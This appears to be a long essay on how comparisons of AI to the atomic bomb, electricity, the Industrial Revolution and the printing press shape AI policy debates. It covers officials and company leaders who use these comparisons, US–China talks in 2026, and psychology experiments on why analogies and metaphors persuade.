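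Studies that compare AI to nuclear technology fall into four areas: the early years of a powerful technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and safety regulation within one country. Studies in the last area have little to do with bombs and look instead at nuclear power stations, aircraft and medicines. They suggest that AI companies should prove that risks stay below a fixed limit, report accidents and near misses, and perhaps carry insurance against disasters. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic, which makes sense because a government can regulate companies on its own territory without a rival's consent.

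The review's central finding is that comparing AI to the atomic bomb can be useful even if the two are not closely alike. For example, researchers can learn from the Baruch Plan's failure even if chips are unlike uranium. This answers critics who think a list of differences is enough to dismiss the comparison.

But the review's method makes that conclusion more likely. Hatz excluded works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, and works that made no recommendations. The review would also miss someone who studied nuclear history, found nothing useful in it and wrote about aviation instead. It covers how scholars use the comparison, not whether it helps the officials who hear it. An official may remember only the words "Manhattan Project" even when a scholar has taken a careful warning from 1946.

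Horowitz and Kahn argue that time officials spend on an "IAEA for AI" is time lost for more practical work through existing bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Their most important argument is that AI, unlike the bomb, has no threshold at which it gains strategic value. A country either has the bomb or it doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas slightly better AI gives a country a slightly larger advantage.

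Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might create a threshold if the first country to build it gained a lasting advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would, and this is their main disagreement with Horowitz and Kahn. If AI only ever gives gradual advantages, stopping any single project isn't worth a war, and both MAIM and a crash programme lose much of their purpose. Whether the advantage would last depends on what a superintelligence could do, which nobody can learn from the history of the bomb.

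Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what countries do with AI than what they possess. As a precedent, they cite Barack Obama and Xi Jinping's 2015 pledge not to steal intellectual property by cyberattack, which they made although neither country could remove the other's ability to do so. Klyman and Piliero also cite the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. They suggest that the United States and China could share safety technology, as the United States did when it gave the Soviets electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

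A 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article on the trouble with the analogy, quoted by Gibbons, stresses that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. No country has ever sold nuclear weapons to the public, so nuclear history contains no example of how to withdraw them after such a release.

Gibbons thinks that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy, but that they usefully warn against leaving enormous decisions to one person. Members of Congress have proposed bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear countries require more than one person to agree. The same reasoning would support requiring a second approval before a company releases a very powerful model. Gibbons also wants to give the American government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is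 hard to reconcile with a race.

### A project with shareholders

The economic historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects to the Manhattan Project comparison for a different reason. Private fortunes, risky debt and complicated finance pay for the AI race, whereas the American government paid for the bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and nobody could buy shares in it. Tooze repeats a colleague's observation that winding it down would not have caused a stock market crash.

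The colleague, Esteban Actis, went further and wrote that halting the AI boom in 2026 would bring down the American economy. That claim is harder to support, because Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American output by only about 0.3% by November 2026, or about 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. The larger danger is a financial crash that ruins lenders, which could cost far more than the boom had added.

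Tooze's objection matters most for policies of restraint. A president who agreed to pause AI would impose losses on shareholders, banks and pension funds, and they would fight the pause. Financial losses also make MAIM a less believable threat, because an attack on data centres would hurt investors in many countries, perhaps including the attacker's own.

The Manhattan Project had no shareholders, but it was still hard to stop. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the original reason for building the bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos a few months earlier, after learning that Germany was not building one, but almost everyone else kept working until the test in July. People continue with dangerous projects for reasons besides money, such as momentum, curiosity and the hope of using the result.

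### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

American policy now combines racing with some restraint. President Trump says "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they don't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). Within the country, the government relies mostly on voluntary promises. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, a modest kind of inspector, by the end of December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons.

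The talks with China have mostly concerned behaviour. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, from Axios, reports that after a summit in September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Klyman and Piliero had a similar suggestion, which was to adapt the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies warned each other of dangerous manoeuvres. In their version, countries would notify each other of AI incidents or the start of large training runs.

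The United States and China restrict each other's access to AI technology instead of jointly restricting it, whereas the superpowers joined in restricting the bomb in 1968. The United States limits sales of advanced chips to China, and in October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. This is closer to the nuclear rivalry of the late 1940s than to the partnership of the 1960s.

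Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this agreement. It would also be very hard to verify, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether an officer approved a target.

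## Who uses which comparison, and what they ask for

Officials who call for a Manhattan Project for AI want contracts, electricity and speed. When company leaders, commentators and the Pope compare AI with the past, they usually want something too. The table lists some of the best-known examples.

| Speaker | When and to whom | Comparison | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng, Baidu | January 2017, a business audience at Stanford | Electricity | Pay unemployed people to study |
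| Sundar Pichai, Google | January 2018, the World Economic Forum in Davos | Fire and electricity | Cooperate as on climate change, and demilitarise AI |
| Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher | February 2023, readers of the *Wall Street Journal* | The printing press | New ideas about how people should think alongside machines |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2025, a comedian's podcast | The Manhattan Project | None in the remark itself |
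| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026, Davos | Selling nuclear weapons to North Korea | Stop selling advanced chips to China |
| Bhaskar Chakravorti, Tufts University | March 2026, readers of *Foreign Policy* | Nuclear weapons | More coordination |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | April 2026, a technology podcast | Electricity and ordinary computer chips | Rules that let Nvidia sell worldwide |
| Pope Leo XIV | May 2026, guests at the Vatican | The Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons | "Disarm" AI and use it for everyone's benefit |
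| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Published June 2026, an audience at Stanford | Ten times the Industrial Revolution | Adaptable regulation and economic planning |

### The heads of AI companies

Ng gave his talk on 25 January 2017, according to Cummings's *Video of the Week* (2017). By the time he made the same comparison at MIT, he had left Baidu and founded deeplearning.ai, which teaches people to use AI. The university's announcement, MIT CSAIL's *Andrew Ng*, said he would explain how AI "can transform your business". Ng had also co-founded Coursera, which sells online courses, so he stood to gain if companies trained their staff in AI or governments paid unemployed people to study. But Lynch reports that he told the Stanford audience AI would compete directly with many people for jobs. He wanted Silicon Valley to acknowledge this, and complained that hype about evil robots was distracting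 from it.

Pichai has made the same comparison to different audiences for years. At Davos he called AI "something more profound than electricity or fire", according to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018). He said much the same at a San Francisco town hall that month and on the US television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Gizmodo (2018) was sceptical, pointing out that AI was central to Google's business and had been a big part of its pitch for new phones.

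Listeners can infer little about AI from a comparison with fire, because people learned to control fire in prehistory and nobody recorded how fast its use spread or who lost out. They can infer only that AI is important, useful, and dangerous if mishandled, which is about as much as Pichai claimed when he spoke of harnessing the benefits "while minimising the downsides". The comparison also doesn't support his request. No countries ever negotiated a treaty on fire, so he used the Paris climate agreement as a second precedent.

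In August 2025 Hassabis told the *Guardian* that AI would bring change "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster" (Crouse (2025), in *Google's Hassabis*). At Stanford he multiplied the two figures to get a change a hundred times that of the Industrial Revolution, and called even this "probably an underestimate", according to the transcript in McDowell (2026). The hundredfold figure describes the rate of change, because ten times as much change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much change per year.

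Hassabis didn't say what he was measuring. Suppose he meant income. Output per person a little more than tripled in the nineteenth century, on the estimates that Muehlhauser used. A rise ten times as large would be about 34-fold, which would take growth of about 42% a year to achieve in a decade. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected 3.5% even if AI progressed extremely rapidly. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he was "a little bit astounded" by economists who ask where AI is in the output figures. He wants them to start planning for a world of abundance, and wants regulation that can change as quickly as AI does.

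Altman compared AI to nuclear technology before OpenAI had a product to sell. Picciano quotes a CNBC report that he likened it to nuclear fission when he was president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. In July 2025, on the comedian Theo Von's popular podcast, he compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project and spoke of scientists who look at their creation and ask, "what have we done?" Fortune (2025) reports that he agreed with almost all of Von's doubts while offering a hopeful vision.

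Amodei's best-known essays cover the benefits and dangers of AI separately. *Machines of Loving Grace* is about curing diseases and ending poverty, and *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, is about the dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei expects AI to surpass people at essentially everything within a few years if progress continues at its current rate, and warns of massive job losses. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* describes the second essay as a pivot, but thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, considers it entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before. The essay's title compares AI to adolescence, which is a milder comparison than the bomb because most people survive adolescence. Amodei used the nuclear comparison when he wanted a particular policy on chips.

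### The quarrel over chips

Amodei's remark that selling AI chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea annoyed Huang, whose company, Nvidia, makes graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip that runs most AI. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports that he told a class at Stanford that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs. He said he recommends them to his family but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody.

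This answer works only if a chip corresponds to the bomb. A commenter on the article suggested a better match, that one GPU is "like 0.001% of an atomic bomb factory". In an April 2026 interview with Huang on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel compared chips to enriched uranium, which also has good and bad uses. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and said one might as well say the same of microprocessors, memory chips or electricity. Patel pointed out that the United States does restrict exports of equipment for making advanced memory chips.

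Huang's stronger argument was that China can make its own chips. If he is right, the comparison with uranium fails on the point that matters for policy, as Horowitz and Kahn also argue. Patel cited estimates that China could produce only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States, and said that the heads of Chinese AI companies complain of a shortage. Huang replied that China has so much energy that it can run more of its older chips. They disagree mainly about how many chips China can make and how good they are, which can't be settled by looking at nuclear history.

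Huang asked for "more balanced" regulation so that Nvidia could win business around the world. Miessler (2026), in *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, accepts part of Huang's argument but thinks Huang's income kept him from hearing the other side. Amodei's position also suits his company, because a chip shortage would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But it may hurt Anthropic too, since Anthropic runs some of its models on GPUs and Amodei was attacking the largest maker of them.

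Someone can reject the comparison with the bomb and still want something that resembles arms control. In the same interview, Huang said he wanted American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other and agree on what not to use AI for, which is close to what Klyman and Piliero proposed after studying nuclear diplomacy.

Huang also promotes AI by contrasting it with the atomic bomb. Zuhair, in *“No One Needs Atomic Bombs, Everyone Needs AI,” Says NVIDIA CEO*, reports that Huang drew this contrast while urging countries to build their own AI infrastructure, for which Nvidia would sell many of the chips.

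### The Pope, the printing press and the historians of progress

Pope Leo XIV compared AI to the Industrial Revolution on 10 May 2025, two days after his election. He told the cardinals that he had taken his name partly because of Leo XIII, who wrote *Rerum Novarum*, an 1891 encyclical (a formal papal letter) about the conditions of industrial workers. He said the Church now had to respond to "another industrial revolution" and to AI (*Pope Leo*, US Conference of Catholic Bishops, 2025). He later signed an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*.

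When Pope Leo XIV presented his encyclical on 25 May 2026, he described AI as a transformation "of similar magnitude" to industrialisation, "with perhaps even greater consequences". The Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) prints his address, in which he also recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament and said that AI "needs to be disarmed". He meant that it should be freed from uses that lead to "domination, exclusion and death", not that people should get rid of it. He said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone.

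The industrial comparison gives the Church a precedent for speaking about AI. Fortune (2026) credits *Rerum Novarum* with helping to reshape economic policy around the rights of workers. But Leo XIII wrote it 122 years after Watt's steam engine patent, when British wages had been rising for decades. Leo XIV is addressing AI less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, so he has a better chance of influencing how it develops but less evidence of how it will affect workers.

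Kissinger, a former American secretary of state, Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at MIT, compared AI to the printing press in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*. They argued that AI could change human thinking more than anything since printing was invented. They relied mostly on a contrast with printing, which helped scholars spread ideas that others could check and build on, whereas a chatbot gives answers without showing how it reached them. They feared that people would understand less even as they knew more.

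Chakravorti (2026), who teaches business, objected in *Foreign Policy* to "reflexively drawing technological parallels with the Industrial Revolution or electrification" and would rather compare AI to nuclear weapons. Both involve risks to whole systems, a need for coordination, and early years of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. These similarities mostly concern politics and markets, so the objection that software doesn't explode doesn't apply to them. But some of them fit the Industrial Revolution equally well. British investors speculated wildly in railway shares in the 1840s, and few institutions could cope with the new factory towns. The case for preferring the bomb therefore rests on brinkmanship and the scale of the risk.

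Some people use history to calm fears about AI. Schlott (2026) calls history "a helpful guide" in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation. Schlott compares AI with technology in general instead of one event, which makes the claim easier to defend but less informative. Most inventions did improve life a little, but the closest precedents for AI may be the few that changed a whole society. The first farmers and many English workers of the early nineteenth century did not live to see the benefits of such changes. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose drastic regulation, but they argue from how slowly people adopt technology, which is easier to test.

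### Interest, profession or belief

Financial interest fits the quarrel over chips well, but it is less useful for explaining why the heads of rival AI companies, which sell similar products, choose different comparisons. Even within the same group of companies, Pichai compares AI to fire and electricity, while Hassabis compares it to the Industrial Revolution.

People's professions also seem to influence which comparison they choose. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, writes that strategists think of nuclear weapons "above all" when a new technology enters international politics. Kempe, who heads the foreign policy think tank the Atlantic Council, has called AI the most consequential technology race "since the dawn of the nuclear age". *Meet the Bulletin's new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) calls nuclear weapons "the obvious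 analogue", a natural choice for a magazine founded by Manhattan Project scientists.

But the exceptions are prominent. Kissinger made his name in 1957 with a book on nuclear weapons, but he compared ChatGPT to the printing press. Chakravorti prefers the comparison to the bomb, although he teaches business, where one would expect comparisons to electricity. Dumbacher writes about international security, yet she expects artificial general intelligence to follow the path of innovations that are not physical weapons.

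Horowitz and Kahn trace the nuclear comparison to strong beliefs about how much good or harm AI could do. Altman's history supports this. In February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Hassabis says he has been working towards AI for 30 years. People who expected AI to matter enormously were more likely to start AI companies, so they now have a financial interest in what they already believed. That interest can't have created beliefs they held before the companies existed, but it may make those beliefs harder to give up.

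Several speakers also change their comparison when the subject changes. In a single speech, the Pope used the industrial comparison to discuss workers and the bomb to discuss war. Hassabis talks about the Industrial Revolution when asked about jobs and public opinion, but when an interviewer mentioned Oppenheimer, he pointed to the nuclear inspectors of the IAEA. Schmidt wrote about printing for newspaper readers in 2023, and two years later about nuclear deterrence for people who work on national security. Kissinger made a similar change within months, writing about arms control for AI with the political scientist Graham Allison. Schmidt's audience changed along with his subject, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

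### Whether the comparisons are marketing

Many critics think company leaders make grand comparisons because they profit from them. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, Pitcher (2026) writes that whenever AI drops out of the news, somebody from the industry announces that it will kill us all, and that the resulting attention brings in investment. Messer (2026) writes in *The death of humanity* that "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." He instead predicts "the most magical age in human history", but he co-founded a company that sells AI software, so the same suspicion applies to his forecast.

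The leaders also accuse one another. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, and at first gave access only to selected organisations. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", though he accepted that some of the safety concerns were real. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and then offering them a shelter for $100 million. OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction", and the idea that a small elite should control AI. Huang had earlier accused Amodei of something similar, which Amodei vehemently denied (Fortune, 2025). Even Hassabis suggested at Stanford that some of his peers might have "ulterior motives", such as raising money.

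Pitcher thinks fear of AI attracts investment, but Huang complained in January 2026 that pessimism was "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful (Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026)). Two months later he was milder, telling other technology leaders that "warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026)).

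Fear has made AI companies less popular. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* cites a survey in which most voters thought AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would do mostly harm. If the warnings are advertising, they have worked badly on the public, but they may still work on investors and corporate customers, who worry about missing out on something powerful.

The usual reply is that some of these leaders ask for limits on their own work. Such requests are better evidence of sincerity when the speaker would have to give something up. Hassabis says he would have preferred to build artificial general intelligence in a research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it took ten years longer, but he gives up nothing by saying so now that the race has begun. The regulation he wants would be a real constraint, though he also wants the leading companies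 to help inform it.

Amodei's case is similarly mixed. Quartz remarks that he delivered his warning "from a podium built out of venture capital". But it also reports him arguing that the rewards of AI are so great that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down. That would include Anthropic, and companies don't normally call themselves untrustworthy. Holding back Mythos probably cost Anthropic some early sales, and it gave software makers time to repair flaws. But it also brought the company enormous attention, so both sides can cite the decision.

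Altman's requests are harder to reconcile with his company's lobbying. After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house in April 2026, Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified, asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric", and said that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that OpenAI had lobbied against a safety bill in California and for a weaker AI law in Europe. It had also backed a bill in Illinois that would limit its liability for serious harm. Someone can sincerely fear AI and still oppose a particular law, but a company that opposes so many gives people reason to doubt its requests for oversight.

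The charge of marketing is weakest against people with nothing to sell, such as the Pope, or Coxon, who gave up a job at Anthropic before warning about the industry. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman used to believe those who called AI a con. He writes in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026) that he changed his mind because the sceptics kept wrongly predicting that AI would stop improving, while the people he had found absurd kept being right. Their record is a good reason to take their forecasts of AI's abilities seriously, but it is weaker support for their forecasts of catastrophe, which nobody has yet been able to check.

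## Why these comparisons persuade

A speaker's motives can explain why they compare AI to the atomic bomb, but not why audiences agree, since most people who accept the comparison have no stake in promoting it. Psychologists and political scientists have studied for decades how people reason from past events, mostly in cases involving war or crime. They have found several reasons why comparisons convince people, some much better supported than others.

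### Events that come easily to mind

People tend to rely on whatever they can remember easily, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Almost every American adult has heard of Hiroshima, but few know that factory owners took decades to rearrange their machines around electric motors. A comparison to the bomb therefore needs no explanation, and a listener can mistake its familiarity for a good fit. The historian Ernest May found in 1973 that policymakers, too, tended to use the first comparison they thought of without checking whether it suited the case, according to a review of the research by Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*.

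Which events people remember easily depends partly on their age. Schuman and Corning (2006), in *Comparing Iraq to Vietnam*, asked people in five American states whether the Iraq War was more like the Vietnam War or the Second World War. People who were alive during the Vietnam War were more likely to choose Vietnam. *Cognitive Shortcuts and Public Support for Intervention* analysed 1,080 survey questions about American military operations between 1981 and 2016. It found that the availability heuristic and wording that echoed the White House predicted public support better than the purpose of the operation did.

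Superficial similarities can also bring a case to mind. Early experiments found that people often overlook a useful precedent they know well and recall one that merely looks similar, though the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that later researchers disputed this. To test whether such similarities can change people's advice, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, gave 42 political science students a fictional international crisis and asked what the United States should do. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. These details have no bearing on whether to intervene, but students who read the version with hints of the Second World War recommended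 a more forceful response.

Gilovich found the same effect in sport. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. The agreement between all three studies is some evidence for the effect, but they involved only 74 people in total. If the students were split equally into two groups, each group had 21 members, and samples this small often exaggerate an effect or show one by chance.

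If Gilovich was right, the setting of a speech may affect how persuasive its analogies are. Chris Wright, for example, called for a "Manhattan Project 2" at one of the original project's sites. The location may have made the comparison feel more natural, though it is no evidence that AI resembles the bomb.

### A story that already has an ending

People also know how past events turned out. In 1942 the physicists at the laboratories that preceded Los Alamos didn't know whether a bomb would work, but anyone who hears about the Manhattan Project today knows that it did. Knowing an outcome also tends to make people overestimate how predictable it was. When a speaker compares AI to the project, listeners can easily assume that AI will match its success as well as its effort.

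The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that people build the best story they can from the information they have, and that "if it is a good story, you believe it". Defense One's *Cognitive Science Helps Explain How We Blunder Into War* (2018) quotes him to explain why American policymakers did not realise how little they knew about Vietnam. A coherent story can hide gaps in the evidence, and a historical story is usually more coherent than the scattered facts about a new technology.

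How a story turns out also depends on when the speaker ends it. By 1840, British workers had received little of the gains from industrialization, and a speaker who stops there leaves out the following decades, when wages nearly caught up by 1900. Similarly, the story of the bomb ends in an American victory if the speaker stops in August 1945, before the United States lost its monopoly in 1949.

Tooze thinks that historical comparisons mostly console people. In his account, people who feel uncertain turn to history and find a story that ends well, in which the Allies defeated fascism, governments managed the nuclear arms race, and the West won the Cold War. Speakers usually leave the happy ending unstated, which Tooze thinks makes it more comforting. He also notes that people talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

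This fits the American officials who want to race China. In their version of the story, the United States gets the bomb first, which suggests that money and urgency will be enough again. It doesn't fit the Center for AI Safety, which compared AI to nuclear war to alarm people, or Scott Galloway, who asked whether Americans would have let Oppenheimer sell bombs to companies. Also, not everyone survived the original crisis, since the two bombs killed more than 100,000 people.

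Even when a speaker cites nuclear history as a warning, it offers some reassurance, because humanity is still here. Suppose a civilisation faces ten crises, each with a 10% chance of destroying it. It has about a 35% chance of surviving all ten, and if it does, its historians will know only of crises it survived. People can only compare AI to past dangers that humanity survived, so survival is weak evidence that those dangers were small.

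### Pictures in place of probabilities

Someone who pictures a mushroom cloud has an idea of how bad AI could be, but not of how likely that is. A 1% chance of catastrophe produces the same mental picture as a 50% chance, although the expected number of deaths is 50 times higher at 50%. Similarly, a listener who hears AI compared to electricity and pictures a brightly lit city isn't thinking about the chance that the technology will disappoint.

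There is little direct evidence of how much this matters in policy. In a catalogue for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas reports that comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops strongly influenced early debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. Both comparisons came with memorable images of harm and with real arguments, such as the fact that asbestos fibres can damage the lungs, so a case study can't easily separate the effect of the images from that of the arguments.

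### Premises that stay out of sight

A comparison can also lead people to accept premises that the speaker would otherwise have to defend. An essay published by the Rockefeller Foundation contrasts calls for "an FDA for AI" with calls for "an MPAA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration is a government agency that approves medicines, while the Motion Picture Association of America is an industry body that rates films. People who debate which body is the better model have already accepted that AI is one industry with a definite set of products. The essay argues instead that AI is a general-purpose technology found in products of every kind.

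Analogies in legal arguments can also contain hidden premises. In a copyright case that Maas describes, artists called image generators "sophisticated collage tools", which implies that the software stores copies of their pictures. Critics replied that the software is more like an art inspector who measures every picture, which implies that it stores none. A judge who accepts either analogy also accepts its answer to a technical question that experts could check directly.

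Listeners often don't work out a comparison in full. In the Gulf War study mentioned earlier, *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) surveyed students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on the first two days after the war began in January 1991. The students took the match between Saddam Hussein and Hitler as given, and looked for matches for President Bush, the United States, Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Of the 122 students who attempted this, 39, or nearly a third, offered no match for Bush, even though he had ordered the attack and newspapers and television were full of the comparison that week. Some may have thought that no good match existed, which the instructions allowed.

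Spellman and Holyoak analysed the 42 students who knew the main participants in the Second World War and gave usable answers for Bush and the countries.

| Match for Bush | United States matched with itself in the 1940s | United States matched with Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Winston Churchill | 6 | 13 |

In 34 of the 42 answers, students matched Bush with the leader of the country they matched with the United States. Their choice of country also affected other matches. Of the 16 students who matched the United States with itself and found a match for Saudi Arabia, half chose Britain for Saudi Arabia, while none of the seven who matched the United States with Britain did so.

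The study can't show whether the comparison increased support for the war, because the researchers told students to assume the comparison was valid. But it does suggest how a comparison can unite people who understand it differently. For example, two people can agree that AI is like the bomb even if one thinks of OpenAI as the Manhattan Project and the other thinks of it as a company that enriches uranium.

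### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on whether comparisons change people's views on policy are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, first asked 28 people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. They wanted to hunt down the beast, and to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. The researchers then gave other people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. The report described crime as a beast for some readers and as a virus for others, but gave both groups the same crime figures.

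The table shows the share of people who favoured policing and punishment over social reform. In the last two experiments, people chose an issue to investigate rather than proposing a solution.

| What people read | After "beast" | After "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Several phrases comparing crime to a beast or a virus | 74% | 56% |
| A single word, "beast" or "virus", in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
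| No metaphor, but a task beforehand asking for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" | 64% | 65% |
| A single word in the first sentence, then a choice of issues to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| The same, but with the metaphor in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

Thinking about the word "beast" had no effect unless the text applied it to crime. The metaphor also had no effect on the choice of issue when it came at the end of the text, which suggests that it changes how people interpret what they read next. In the first experiment, only 15 of the 485 students named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most. Most named the crime statistics. In a later paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported an effect even on people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read.

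Other researchers had trouble finding the effect. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands with 253 people and three in the United States with 259, 252 and 1,026. They added a neutral version that called crime "a problem". They also tested texts that left out phrases that might have reinforced the metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened". In the two experiments that asked for people's opinions both before and after they read the text, reading it made them favour enforcement more, whichever word it used for crime.

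Their largest experiment had enough people to give a good chance of detecting even a small effect. Enforcement was the first choice of 53% of those who read "beast", 55% of those who read "virus" and 56% of those who read "problem". These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and "beast" readers chose enforcement slightly less often than "virus" readers, the opposite of the original result.

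Thibodeau and Boroditsky, in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that public opinion about crime had shifted since they collected their original data between 2008 and 2011, and reported new experiments in which the metaphor still had an effect. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, also found an effect when they asked people to suggest their own solutions. It made no difference whether the text used a metaphor or a simile, so saying that AI "is" the new electricity may be no more persuasive than saying it is "like" electricity.

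Steen and colleagues asked people to rank five ready-made measures, and a metaphor may have more influence on people who have to think of a solution themselves. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky also found effects with ready-made lists, so that can't be the whole explanation. A metaphor probably shifts opinion in some circumstances, but the gap of nearly 18 points in the first experiment is an unreliable estimate of how much.

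### Experiments with historical comparisons

Blair and colleagues tested historical comparisons directly, in three online experiments with 4,444 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 and how the president responded. In some versions the president justified the decision with a comparison:

- **Munich**, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, for defending Taiwan against a Chinese invasion.
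- **The Cuban missile crisis**, for a naval blockade of a Chinese base in Panama.
- **The Bosnian War**, for protecting the Rohingya minority in Myanmar.
- **The Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War**, for bombing Iranian nuclear sites without trying to overthrow the government.

A comparison raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by an average of 7.4 percentage points. It also raised favourable views of the president's personal qualities, such as competence and knowledge of history, by an average of 14.2 points. A company leader who compares AI with the Industrial Revolution might gain a reputation for wisdom, even among listeners who don't change their minds about AI.

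Most of the evidence compares a president who cites history with one who gives no reason. In the third experiment, Blair and colleagues added a version in which State and Defense Department experts gave the same warning as the Munich comparison. They found no detectable difference between the two, though the Munich comparison did better than an appeal to the president's "gut". *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), the published version of the study, adds that appeals to experts seem to persuade in similar ways. This suggests that much of the advantage comes from giving a reason, and that citing history may have no special power to persuade.

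The comparisons with Vietnam and the Philippines had no clear effect. Blair and colleagues suggest this is because the comparisons gave people a reason to avoid regime change in Iran but no direct reason to bomb nuclear sites. If that is right, a comparison should persuade people most when it supports a particular action. Calling AI "another Industrial Revolution" might then impress an audience without increasing support for any law.

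Analogies can also stir emotions without changing policy preferences. *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), by Yehonatan Abramson and colleagues, tested excerpts from speeches by Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky. Zelensky had chosen comparisons to suit each audience, including the Second World War for Britain, Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the United States, and the Holocaust for Germany and Israel. The excerpts stirred emotions in all four countries but increased support for aiding Ukraine only in Israel, where people already thought their government was doing too little.

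People's existing opinions can also affect whether a comparison persuades them. Blair and colleagues cite a study in Chile in which comparing police brutality to repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to support it. In their own study, the effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans in most cases. But they write that most of the earlier evidence pointed to weak effects or none.

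### Whether leaders reason from comparisons

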